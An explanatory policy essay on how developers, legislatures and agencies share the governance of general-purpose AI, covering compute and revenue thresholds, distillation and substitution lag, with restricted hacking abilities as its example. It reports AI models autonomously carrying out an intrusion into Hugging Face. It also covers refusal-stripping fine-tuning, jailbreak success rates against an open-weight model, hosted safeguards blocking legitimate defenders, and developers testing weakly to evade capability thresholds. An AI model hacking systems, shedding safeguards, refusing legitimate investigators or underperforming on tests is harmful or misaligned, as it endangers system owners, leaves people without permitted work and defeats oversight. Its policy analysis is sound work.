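# Why no single institution can govern general-purpose AI, and how developers, legislatures and agencies can share the work

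## What has to be governed, and who can govern it

A general-purpose AI model is software that can do many unrelated tasks, including some that its developer did not plan for. The same model may draft a contract, translate a letter, write a computer program and search other people's programs for security flaws. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on the best-known of these models. Governing such a model means setting limits on what it can do, who may use it and for what, and enforcing those limits. Developers, legislatures and government agencies all try to do this, but they have different powers and deal with different parts of the problem.

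### How a model reaches its users

A developer trains a model on a very large body of examples. Whenever the output is wrong, the training software adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections, which are recorded as numbers called *weights*. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, but the weights are files that can be copied for almost nothing.

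*Frontier models* are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that qualify keep changing. Statutes that use the term define it differently.

A *hosted model* runs on the servers of its developer or a partner, and users reach it through an app or through an interface that lets their own software send it requests. The developer can monitor traffic, refuse requests, close accounts and correct a fault for everyone at once. An *open-weight model* has weights that anyone can download. Users run it on their own machines, where the developer can neither monitor its use nor recall it. Some arrangements fall in between. OpenAI has let customers adapt a hosted model without handing over its weights, and Meta has attached restrictive licence terms to its downloadable Llama models.

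Two techniques let other people build on a finished model. *Fine-tuning* is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. A hospital might fine-tune a model on X-ray images, and a malicious user can fine-tune an open-weight model until it no longer refuses harmful requests. *Distillation* trains one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher", so that the student gains some of the teacher's abilities. It doesn't require the teacher's weights, so a model can be distilled even if its developer keeps it hosted. Some researchers have produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Because distillation needs a stronger model to imitate, it spreads existing abilities more readily than it creates new ones.

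### An example: hacking abilities for vetted defenders only

One possible rule is that a model's strongest hacking abilities should go only to vetted defenders. The case for it is that the skill that lets a security team find and repair a flaw also lets an attacker exploit it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives this as the reason for the company's own restrictions. Withholding the skill from everyone would hurt the people who do the repairs. Organisations with early access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's strongest family of models for this work, found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026.

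That count comes from Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters story that also describes how Anthropic now applies the rule. Anthropic's generally available models block most security work, but approved users get fewer blocks, in three tiers. The Defense tier covers tasks such as analysing malicious software. The Red Team tier, open only to organisations, adds authorised attacks on a client's systems to find their weak points. A small Specialized tier, with the fewest restrictions, is for organisations authorised to test things like power grids and flight systems. Anthropic and the US government vet its members together.

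OpenAI runs a similar scheme. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it announced that it would extend the scheme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, with a specially fine-tuned model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for the highest tiers. The safeguards described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* still block credential theft, the deployment of malicious software and the exploitation of third parties' systems, even for approved defenders.

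### Copies, suppliers and uses

Anyone who adopts such a rule must account for three numbers: the copies of a model, the suppliers of equivalent models, and the uses of each model. The *scale problem* is that these numbers grow together. Anyone able to fine-tune a downloadable copy can become a supplier. Competition among suppliers lowers prices, and people find more uses for cheaper models. Heavier use of a hosted model also puts more of its outputs into circulation, and others can use them to distil new models. Controlling a single copy, supplier or use does not affect the others.

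Withdrawing a model does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. In 2024 Microsoft researchers released a language model, WizardLM 2, and withdrew it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded it and reposted it on GitHub and Hugging Face, two large sites for sharing software and models, as 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. Hosting sites have the same problem. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, deleted at least 50,000 models that imitate real people. Its users moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, often under names like "Test model", and built a separate search page for finding them, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still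 considers removal from the big platforms a significant barrier to casual misusers, though not to motivated ones.

The number of suppliers matters even when every copy of one model is secured. In July 2026 an autonomous AI system carried out an intrusion into Hugging Face from start to finish. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions with hosted frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days.

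GLM-5.2 was a *substitute* here, meaning another model that can do the restricted task about as well and is not under the restriction. The time between a restriction and the first available substitute is the *substitution lag*, which was evidently zero for reading attack logs. But making sense of a log is easier than discovering new flaws in well-tested software, and a model that is good enough for the first task may be much worse than Mythos at the second. The people the safeguards stopped were defenders, but an attacker could have downloaded GLM-5.2 just as easily.

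*Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) illustrates the difficulty of governing uses with a hypothetical restaurant that installs a model to take orders and pass them to the kitchen. A regulator could set a standard for that use, such as a minimum percentage of correct orders. If the restaurant then lets the same model answer customers' questions about allergens, where a wrong answer can kill, the standard for orders doesn't cover the new use, even though nobody has changed the model.

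Regulators can hardly expect to foresee the uses of a general-purpose model in enough detail to write a standard for each, when even developers are often surprised by what their own models can do. Coglianese, a law professor, and Crum, a computer scientist, compare such a model to a Swiss army knife whose owners keep finding new things to do with it. A regulator can describe good performance for a single-purpose tool, such as a program that classifies tumours. But developers train a general-purpose model broadly, for jobs they do not yet know about, and users then steer it by rewording their requests, with no access to its inner workings. The danger also depends on the user. An experienced lawyer will probably notice when a model invents a court case, but a prisoner representing himself probably will not.

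Coglianese and Crum concede that developers can observe a broad range of foreseeable uses, and that a standard may work well once somebody has built a general model into a narrow product, such as a citation checker. Their argument therefore rules out a complete list of uses, but a legislature can still name a few that it considers intolerable. This is difficult in the hacking case because the intolerable use and the desirable one both begin with a request to find the flaw in a program.

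### What each institution has the power to do

A developer has powers of design, access and contract. It decides what the model is trained on, which requests the model refuses, who may have an account and what customers must agree to. OpenAI used its power of design when it fine-tuned GPT-5.4-Cyber to refuse less, and its power of contract when it required users of its most permissive models to secure their accounts against phishing. Limits that a developer sets on its own models by policy, contract or technical safeguard are called *self-restriction*. In *The AI power paradox* (2023), Bremmer and Suleyman argued that, outside China, a handful of companies controlled every aspect of the technology, including where anyone could deploy it. Suleyman had co-founded one of those companies. The claim fits hosted models much better than open-weight ones, whose developers give up control of access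 when they release the weights.

A legislature can pass a *statute*, a law that binds everyone it covers, willing or not. A statute can impose general duties, such as testing a model or disclosing the results, and attach penalties to them. The legislature can also create an agency. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for one that would license the most capable systems and could take the licence away, according to Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*. A statute has to define which models it covers, and it can do this with a *compute threshold*, a legal line at a certain number of arithmetic operations in training, such as 10^26. The legislature also controls funding, which is important if, as Coglianese and Crum think, regulators of general-purpose models will need ample resources and unusually skilled staff.

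*Executive oversight* is control by a president, a government or an agency through orders, licences, testing, purchasing or enforcement. A government can demand changes as a large customer. It can also apply old laws to new conduct, as four US agencies undertook to do in 2023 with fraud, discrimination and similar abuses. American agencies need statutory authority for most binding measures. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the Trump administration used several of its powers in June 2026. The president signed an order setting up security tests of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, though participation was described as voluntary. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, and OpenAI, at the administration's request, offered its newest model only to government-approved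 customers.

Courts decide whether such measures are lawful and who pays after a harm, but they act only when somebody brings a case. American states have their own legislatures, agencies and courts, and can regulate AI within their borders except where a national law overrides state laws on the same matter, which is called *preemption*.

Coglianese and Crum conclude that no single law or regulator will be enough. The alternative is *layered governance*, in which several institutions each control a different part of the problem. Layers add protection only to the extent that they fail separately. A leak of model weights is the obvious candidate for a *common-cause failure*, a single event that defeats several controls at once. Meta intended its Llama-1 model for approved researchers, but it leaked onto the internet within days of its release in 2023. The leak defeated two controls, Meta's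 choice of users and the terms those users had accepted.

### Four tests for a control

Instruments as different as a clause in a customer contract and an act of parliament are easier to compare on four tests: reach, speed, knowledge and durability.

A control's *reach* is the set of people and organizations it binds. Techzine's *Italy blocks Chinese DeepSeek over privacy concerns* reports that when Italy's privacy authority blocked the Chinese company's chatbot in 2025, the companies behind it replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The app nevertheless disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but blocking it could not affect the DeepSeek weights that people had already downloaded. For the hacking rule, the most important parties to bind are attackers and the suppliers who would serve them, and a contract between Anthropic and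 a power company binds neither.

*Speed* is how quickly a control can be adopted, and changed when the facts change. Bremmer and Suleyman note that European rules for internet platforms took a decade or more to arrive. Speed should be compared with the substitution lag. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). On that estimate, a restriction on Mythos that takes two years to pass would come too late to keep the ability scarce.

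*Knowledge* is what the holder of a control can see. A developer knows its own model best, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outsiders know little about how most advanced models are built and tested, especially those that companies use only internally. But OpenAI warns that it may see less directly who the user is and what the request is for when it comes through another company's platform. Governments hold classified intelligence about attackers that developers lack. Someone deciding whether an applicant is a genuine defender would want both the developer's information and the government's.

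*Durability* is how hard a control is to drop. Civitai changed its policy on models of real people because payment processors pressured it, but commercial reasons can also lead a company to loosen a policy. The Commerce Department's ban on Anthropic's models was partly gone after two weeks. Repealing a statute normally takes another vote of the legislature, which helps a good rule survive a change of mood but also makes a bad rule harder to correct.

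## Choosing what a rule applies to

A rule that reserves a model's strongest hacking abilities for vetted defenders must define what it covers before anyone can obey it. It can apply to a type of model, a type of developer, an amount of computing power, a measured capability or a use. Each choice leaves different people outside the rule, including some who will have deliberately arranged to avoid it.

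### Models above a compute line

Recent laws on frontier AI define what they cover first by the amount of computation used in training. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers). A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It has heavier duties than other frontier developers. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets out these definitions, which the department must review every year.

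New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, in June 2025 with tests based on training costs. The governor signed it that December, and amendments replaced the cost tests with California's revenue threshold. Illinois has since enacted a frontier law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union's AI Act has a lower compute threshold and no revenue test.

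| Law | Models covered | Developers covered |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Any developer of such a model; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | More than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs; also some distilled models | Over $100 million spent in total on computing to train such models |
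| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | More than 10^25 operations, plus models the European Commission designates | Any provider of such a model |

California's total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, and the training software rewards the attempts that succeed. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the first run, 2.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 10^25 on fine-tuning. No single stage exceeds the threshold, but the total is 1.05 × 10^26, so the statute covers the model. A hospital that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model does not seem to become a frontier developer, because that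 definition depends on how much computing power the hospital itself has used or intends to use. Computing used to run the finished model is not part of training and does not count, even though many models do better when they can work on a problem for longer.

The European threshold is a tenth of California's. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*, point out that neither European nor American regulators have explained why they chose their figures (a FLOP is a floating-point operation). A developer whose model crosses the European threshold can still argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities are high enough. The US Treasury varies its threshold with the danger. Its rule on American investment in Chinese AI prohibits certain deals involving systems trained with more than 10^25 operations,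 but the threshold drops to 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences. A similar rule for hacking would be hard to write. A model trained on gene sequences is recognisable from its data, but hacking skill comes largely from the ordinary computer code that nearly every general-purpose model learns from.

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a developer can apply it before the model exists. A company planning a large training run decides how many chips to use and for how many weeks, so it knows the approximate total in advance, and nearly every company can easily tell that it is far below 10^26 operations. When California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions, the statute requires it to consider whether developers could know their status before training, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders could verify the answer. Compute does well on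 the first two. Even Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, who think compute is a poor measure of danger, want some bright line, because a multi-part qualitative test would leave developers guessing.

Outsiders have much more trouble checking the total. The research group Epoch AI tries to estimate the training compute of notable models, but Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that about half of the 1,102 models in Epoch's database have no figure. Many of the models without a figure are the newest leading ones. The highest estimate, about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An auditor with access to a developer's logs and bills could make better estimates, but a regulator relying on public information would often be unable to tell whether the rule covered a model.

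Legislators could in principle keep updating the thresholds. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, an expert study from March 2025, called for thresholds that are "flexible and readily updated" (quoted in BCLP's *From Veto to Victory*). SB 53 is less flexible. An earlier version let the state's Attorney General adjust the definitions by regulation, but the legislature removed that power to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which take effect only if the legislature passes them. The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027.

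### What happens when good models need less computing

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed this on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the disclosure that many of the models used "considerably less". The post also reports a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. That makes it roughly comparable with California's total, which would be larger if the figure left reinforcement learning out.

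Anthropic may still fall under SB 53 despite the disclosure, because "most" allows exceptions and a developer needs only one model above the threshold to count as a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov thinks the statement is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26 operations, though this is a guess. If they did, the models with the strongest hacking abilities are still covered, and Anthropic has the duties of a large frontier developer because its revenue is far above $500 million.

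But some duties depend on the individual model. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck) notes that California encourages but does not require developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below the line. So Anthropic might have no duty to report an incident caused by a Claude model below the line, even if that model were among the most capable in the world. The definition of an incident can also leave a gap. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models carried out the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, and that the state said the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

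A fixed computing threshold may also stop covering a given ability over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of performance about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. It will fall below the European threshold of 10^25 after about 15 months. If a law takes effect a year after its drafters choose a threshold, developers will by then need only about a sixth as much computing to reach the same performance.

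These figures are rough. The sixfold rate is an average over many tests, and hacking may not follow it. Davidson (2026) also explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many efficiency gains depend on scale. In his invented example, a technique saves only a tenth of the computation in a run of 10^20 operations but makes a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. Gains measured in the biggest runs may therefore shrink as the required run gets smaller, and the requirement would then fall less than sixfold in the second year. Even if it fell only threefold a year, it would drop to about 1.1 × 10^25 operations after two years.

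When SB 53 was new, some lawyers worried about the opposite problem. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) predicted that cheaper computing and more investment might push more and more models over the line. Both problems can occur at once. The computing used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, and at that rate a developer now training with 10^25 operations reaches 10^26 in about 19 months. By then its model may be unremarkable, while a more efficient rival may get a dangerous ability from a training run that no statute covers. Lowering the line sixfold every year would keep models with that ability covered, but it would also catch a growing number of weaker models whose developers used their computing inefficiently.

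Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn add that a threshold can change what developers build. Some might stop training just below it to avoid regulation, and release a model that makes more errors than it would have with further training. That would be an odd choice for a company competing at the frontier, because the duties there are mostly paperwork and a weaker model would lose customers. The incentive to stop early would be stronger if the law required a licence.

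### Distilled and fine-tuned models

Distillation is the easiest way for a capable model to stay under a compute threshold. The distilled model needs far less computing than the original, and because it is a new model, its total starts again from zero on a natural reading of SB 53. According to Gluck's comparison, the version of the RAISE Act passed in June 2025 covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. Above that amount, a firm could not escape the Act by training a huge model, keeping it private and selling a smaller model distilled from it.

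The clause had two weak points. Ordinary developers can distil for much less than $5 million, especially if they want only one ability, such as finding flaws in a particular kind of software. Enforcing it also requires someone to show where a student model's training data came from, and a developer that has quietly collected a rival's outputs is unlikely to volunteer that information.

It is less clear what happened to the distillation clause than to the cost tests around it. The amended act adopted California's approach, and California's definition has no distillation clause. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn still list distillation as part of New York's law, but their description also includes the $100 million cost test that the amendments replaced, so it isn't evidence that the clause survived. For anyone releasing a distilled model in New York, only the amended text is a reliable guide. A proposed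 Arizona bill, HB 4098, uses the original RAISE tests, including the one for distillation.

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a comparable provision for fine-tuning. According to the text in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would itself have been covered if the fine-tuning passed a set amount of computing and cost more than $10 million. The provision would have applied to a company making a serious new product out of somebody else's model. Removing a model's refusals costs far less, so it would not have applied to the attackers who matter most for the hacking rule.

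### Rules that follow the developer

A rule can instead cover everything that a certain kind of company builds. The rule then applies whether the company's best model took 10^25 or 10^27 operations to train, and whether or not the company released it. Revenue is easier to check than compute, and a large company cannot hide its size for long.

SB 53 is only partly a rule of this kind. Its $500 million revenue test applies only to developers that have a model above the compute line. If a rich company learned to train all its models with less compute than that, it would have no obligations under the act, whatever its revenue. Kaplan's disclosure makes that outcome easier to imagine than it was when the legislature chose the numbers.

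Revenue thresholds also miss some firms. A laboratory with billions from investors and nothing yet on sale has little revenue, and even a fast-growing seller may not be covered until the next calendar year. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative published by the California Attorney General, tries to cover such firms with a longer list of measures, including a market value above $10 billion, more than $1 billion in capital raised for AI, over $500 million a year in AI research spending and more than 500 staff working on AI. Spending is probably the most useful addition, since a firm needs computing power before it has customers. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A threshold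 of $500 million a year would have narrowly missed the company in 2023, but at the 2026 quarterly rate its annual spending would be about eighty times that amount.

A company can split itself up to stay below a financial threshold. California counts affiliates' revenue for this reason, but a small firm that licenses a model from a large one, or receives its money without being under its control, may still fall outside the rule. A small developer that is already below the threshold is a bigger problem for the hacking rule. In SB 53, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Yet it raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million during the bill's passage.

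Dropping the size test is the obvious remedy. In November 2026, advisers to California's governor recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Whether that is workable depends on how low the baseline is. Keeping model weights secure would cost a ten-person company some money, but having to pay for independent tests at every stage of training could put it out of business.

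### Rules that follow the computing power

A compute threshold selects models by the amount of computation used to train them. A rule can also apply to the owners of the computers, or limit what a company does with them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains that SB 1047 would have put duties on computing providers as well as developers, whereas SB 53 and RAISE bind only developers. A cloud company can detect a large training run on its own servers, but it cannot tell what the model will be able to do, and it has no role once someone runs the finished weights elsewhere.

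Gains in efficiency undermine this approach too. In a post, backslashN worries that international agreements to slow AI rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, when smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be enough for a dangerous model. Nesov replies that this depends on what the dangerous abilities require. He guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that the newest methods are about three times as efficient, so a model of the same level would still need around 10^26. If so, monitoring large clusters still works for now, but only narrowly. Nesov had earlier guessed 3 × 10^26 for the weaker Opus 4 models too, but he concluded from the disclosure that several of them probably took less than a third of that.

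Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose to regulate how a company divides its computing power. Each company would log the chip-hours and purpose of every job and publish the share of computing power used for each purpose. In their example, research into new capabilities falls from 66% of the total to 20%. They concede that the basic method could not be relied on if companies had a strong motive to cheat, but think that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6%.

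A developer could most easily evade a rule on capability research by relabeling that research as safety work or product development. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, therefore prefer a definition that wrongly includes some harmless work over one that misses work that speeds up AI. Someone also needs access to check what developers are doing. According to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, by Anthropic, the company has published figures on its own allocation and plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data.

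All of this concerns how fast models improve. A limit on research computing might delay the next Mythos, but it does not affect who may use the current one.

### Rules that follow a measured capability

The hacking rule is about an ability, so the most direct trigger is a test of that ability. A capability trigger covers models that are good at hacking, even if they are efficient, distilled or fine-tuned by a small company, and excludes a huge model that is not. Developers already use such triggers in their own policies. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how they name in advance the abilities that would be intolerable without safeguards, then test for them. In one test for biological weapons, novices attempt a simulated sequence of steps, some with the model and some without it, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. A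 hacking test could similarly compare how many unknown flaws security professionals find with and without the model.

The result depends heavily on how hard the testers try. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes two forecasts for tests that include Cybench, a set of hacking problems. The lower one assumes little effort to improve the model's tools and prompts, and the higher one assumes that somebody has optimised them. A developer that wants to stay below a legal threshold can test with poor tools and little time, even though an attacker will use good tools and be patient. The law would have to specify the effort as well as the score, and probably require someone other than the developer to run the test.

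Tests also become less useful as models improve. When MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, appeared in 2020, the best model scored 43.9%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. By 2025 GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%, close to the practical ceiling of about 93%, since some 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A legal threshold of 90% would have covered none of the leading models for years and then would have stopped distinguishing between them. Replacement tests are getting harder to build. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure even as they grow.

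No one can test a model before training it, so a capability trigger gives its developer little warning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed something in between, in which developers would adopt common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. They would not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan agrees that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after that stage. But it does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, through which models gain much of their programming ability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a near doubling in the pace of progress to 2024, about when developers began to put more effort into reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have missed whatever part of the gain came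 from that training.

### Rules that follow the use

Attaching a rule to a use avoids all these measurements. Colorado's legislature did this in 2024 with an act on AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" in fields such as employment, lending, housing and health care. The size of the model and its developer's revenue are irrelevant. A rejected job applicant can complain, and an agency can examine what the employer did. The phrase "substantial factor" is the weak point, because an employer can have a manager approve every recommendation and claim that a person decided.

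For hacking, a use-based rule mostly repeats existing criminal law, since breaking into other people's systems is illegal with or without AI. It is enforced after an attack, if anyone can identify the attacker. Reserving AI hacking capabilities for defenders is meant to stop attacks before they happen.

An author who wants that result should probably use a capability test to decide which models to restrict, and use compute and spending thresholds only to decide who has to run the test. The thresholds can then be low, perhaps 10^25 operations or a few hundred million dollars a year, because a company covered by mistake only has to run a test, not shut out its customers. The European power to designate models below the threshold would help when a small developer's model turns out to be unexpectedly good, but it would come too late if the developer had already published the weights.

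## Estimating how long a restriction lasts before substitutes arrive

A capability test can identify which models have hacking skills worth restricting, but a restriction keeps those skills scarce only until someone else offers them without restrictions. Whoever writes the rule therefore needs at least a rough estimate of this delay, the substitution lag, to judge whether the rule can take effect before substitutes arrive.

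The lag has two parts: the time until another developer acquires the ability, and the time until someone who has it offers it without the restriction. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited it to selected defenders. The Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The ability took about eighteen weeks to reappear at a rival and roughly two more to become available to anyone. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's analysis of the Chinese model, that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

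### How a restricted ability reappears

Rivals can reach an ability through their own research, and a restriction on the first model doesn't stop them. Moonshot, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Interconnects, a newsletter by the researcher Nathan Lambert, attributes its performance to scaling up things the whole field knows about, such as data, algorithms and training environments. Z.ai targeted hacking more directly by having GLM-5.3 practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. An equally capable model is not always a substitute, though. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed Anthropic's Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). But OpenAI also vets the users of its most permissive models, so it would probably have refused an attacker whom Anthropic had turned away.

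Distillation is quicker, because the student model learns from a teacher that already has the ability. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 accused foreign developers of "surreptitious, unauthorized distillation campaigns", and Anthropic has made similar accusations. The memorandum said the resulting models look comparable on some benchmarks but lack the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this was no longer reliably true, citing the hacking skills of Z.ai's earlier GLM 5.1 as a counterexample.

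Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that researchers also suspect Z.ai distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The suspicion is unconfirmed. Z.ai would have had enough time, but not much, to collect GPT-5.5's outputs and train on them, since OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights less than eight weeks later, on 16 June. Mythos is harder to distil than a model on general sale because a distiller would need an account that Anthropic had approved. Restricting access therefore slows distillation somewhat, but a rival can still distil the weaker models that Anthropic sells to everybody and close the remaining gap with its own research.

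Theft or a leak reproduces the whole ability at once, without any training. The best-documented case is still the Llama-1 leak of 2023, which took only days. Nobody can predict a theft from a trend in test scores, so an estimate has to include it as a separate probability, perhaps a few per cent a year for a well-guarded model and much more for a careless developer's. A government that stole a model's weights would also have good reason to keep quiet about it, so every public measurement would show no substitute even though an attacker already had the ability.

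The last route is open release, which gives everyone an ability that one company has acquired. GLM-5.3 is the clearest recent example. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that selected security partners tested the model for two weeks before Z.ai released its weights under the MIT licence, which allows nearly any use. In Anthropic's simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its tests deserve some caution, but the safety nonprofit SaferAI found much the same with the previous version. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

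### Current measurements of the lag

Most measurements of the lag compare the best open-weight models with the best hosted ones. With small variations, they all take an open-weight model's score and look back to when a hosted model first reached it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models trail hosted ones, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that combines many benchmarks. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's hosted Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the open-weight leader was then 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

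The 64 days is a completed substitution lag, the time that a Fable 5.1 level of ability stayed exclusive to hosted models. The 93 days grows by a day every day until the next good open-weight release and then drops, so it depends partly on when it is measured. The completed lag is the relevant figure for someone writing a restriction. For other open-weight models it ranged from 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B) to 175 (Ergo), with Kimi K3 at 95 and DeepSeek-R1 at 130.

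Epoch AI used its own index to measure how far open-weight models lagged behind hosted ones on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, and found an average gap of four months. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up once the older hosted model was no longer significantly better. When the open-weight model had to score strictly higher, the average rose to six months, so a third of the longer estimate depends on how catching up is defined.

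General scores are only a proxy for the hacking ability that the hacking rule covers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking directly, using 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, and "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for it. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as models released four months before it. On "The Last Ones" it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

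AISI later also tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, on three new ranges with stronger defences. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that Kimi was the first open-weight model to perform about as well as Mythos 5 on these ranges. Mythos 5 dates from June and the Kimi weights from November, a lag of about five months. On Raschka's general index, the lag for the same Kimi model was 64 days. Anyone who used the general figure when writing the hacking rule would have expected a substitute about three months too early.

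The lag can also be shorter for hacking than for all subjects combined. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which is about six months older, across all subjects, but level with Claude Opus 4.6, which is only about four months older, on hacking. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research estimated the hacking lag at 5.7 months, based on 291 tasks. In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was as good at hacking as the best hosted models had been six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

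| Measured by | Ability | How far open-weight models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index | 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out; 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | General index | 4 months on average, January to May 2026; 6 under a stricter definition |
| CAISI | General and hacking (GLM-5.2) | About 6 months in general; about 4 on hacking |
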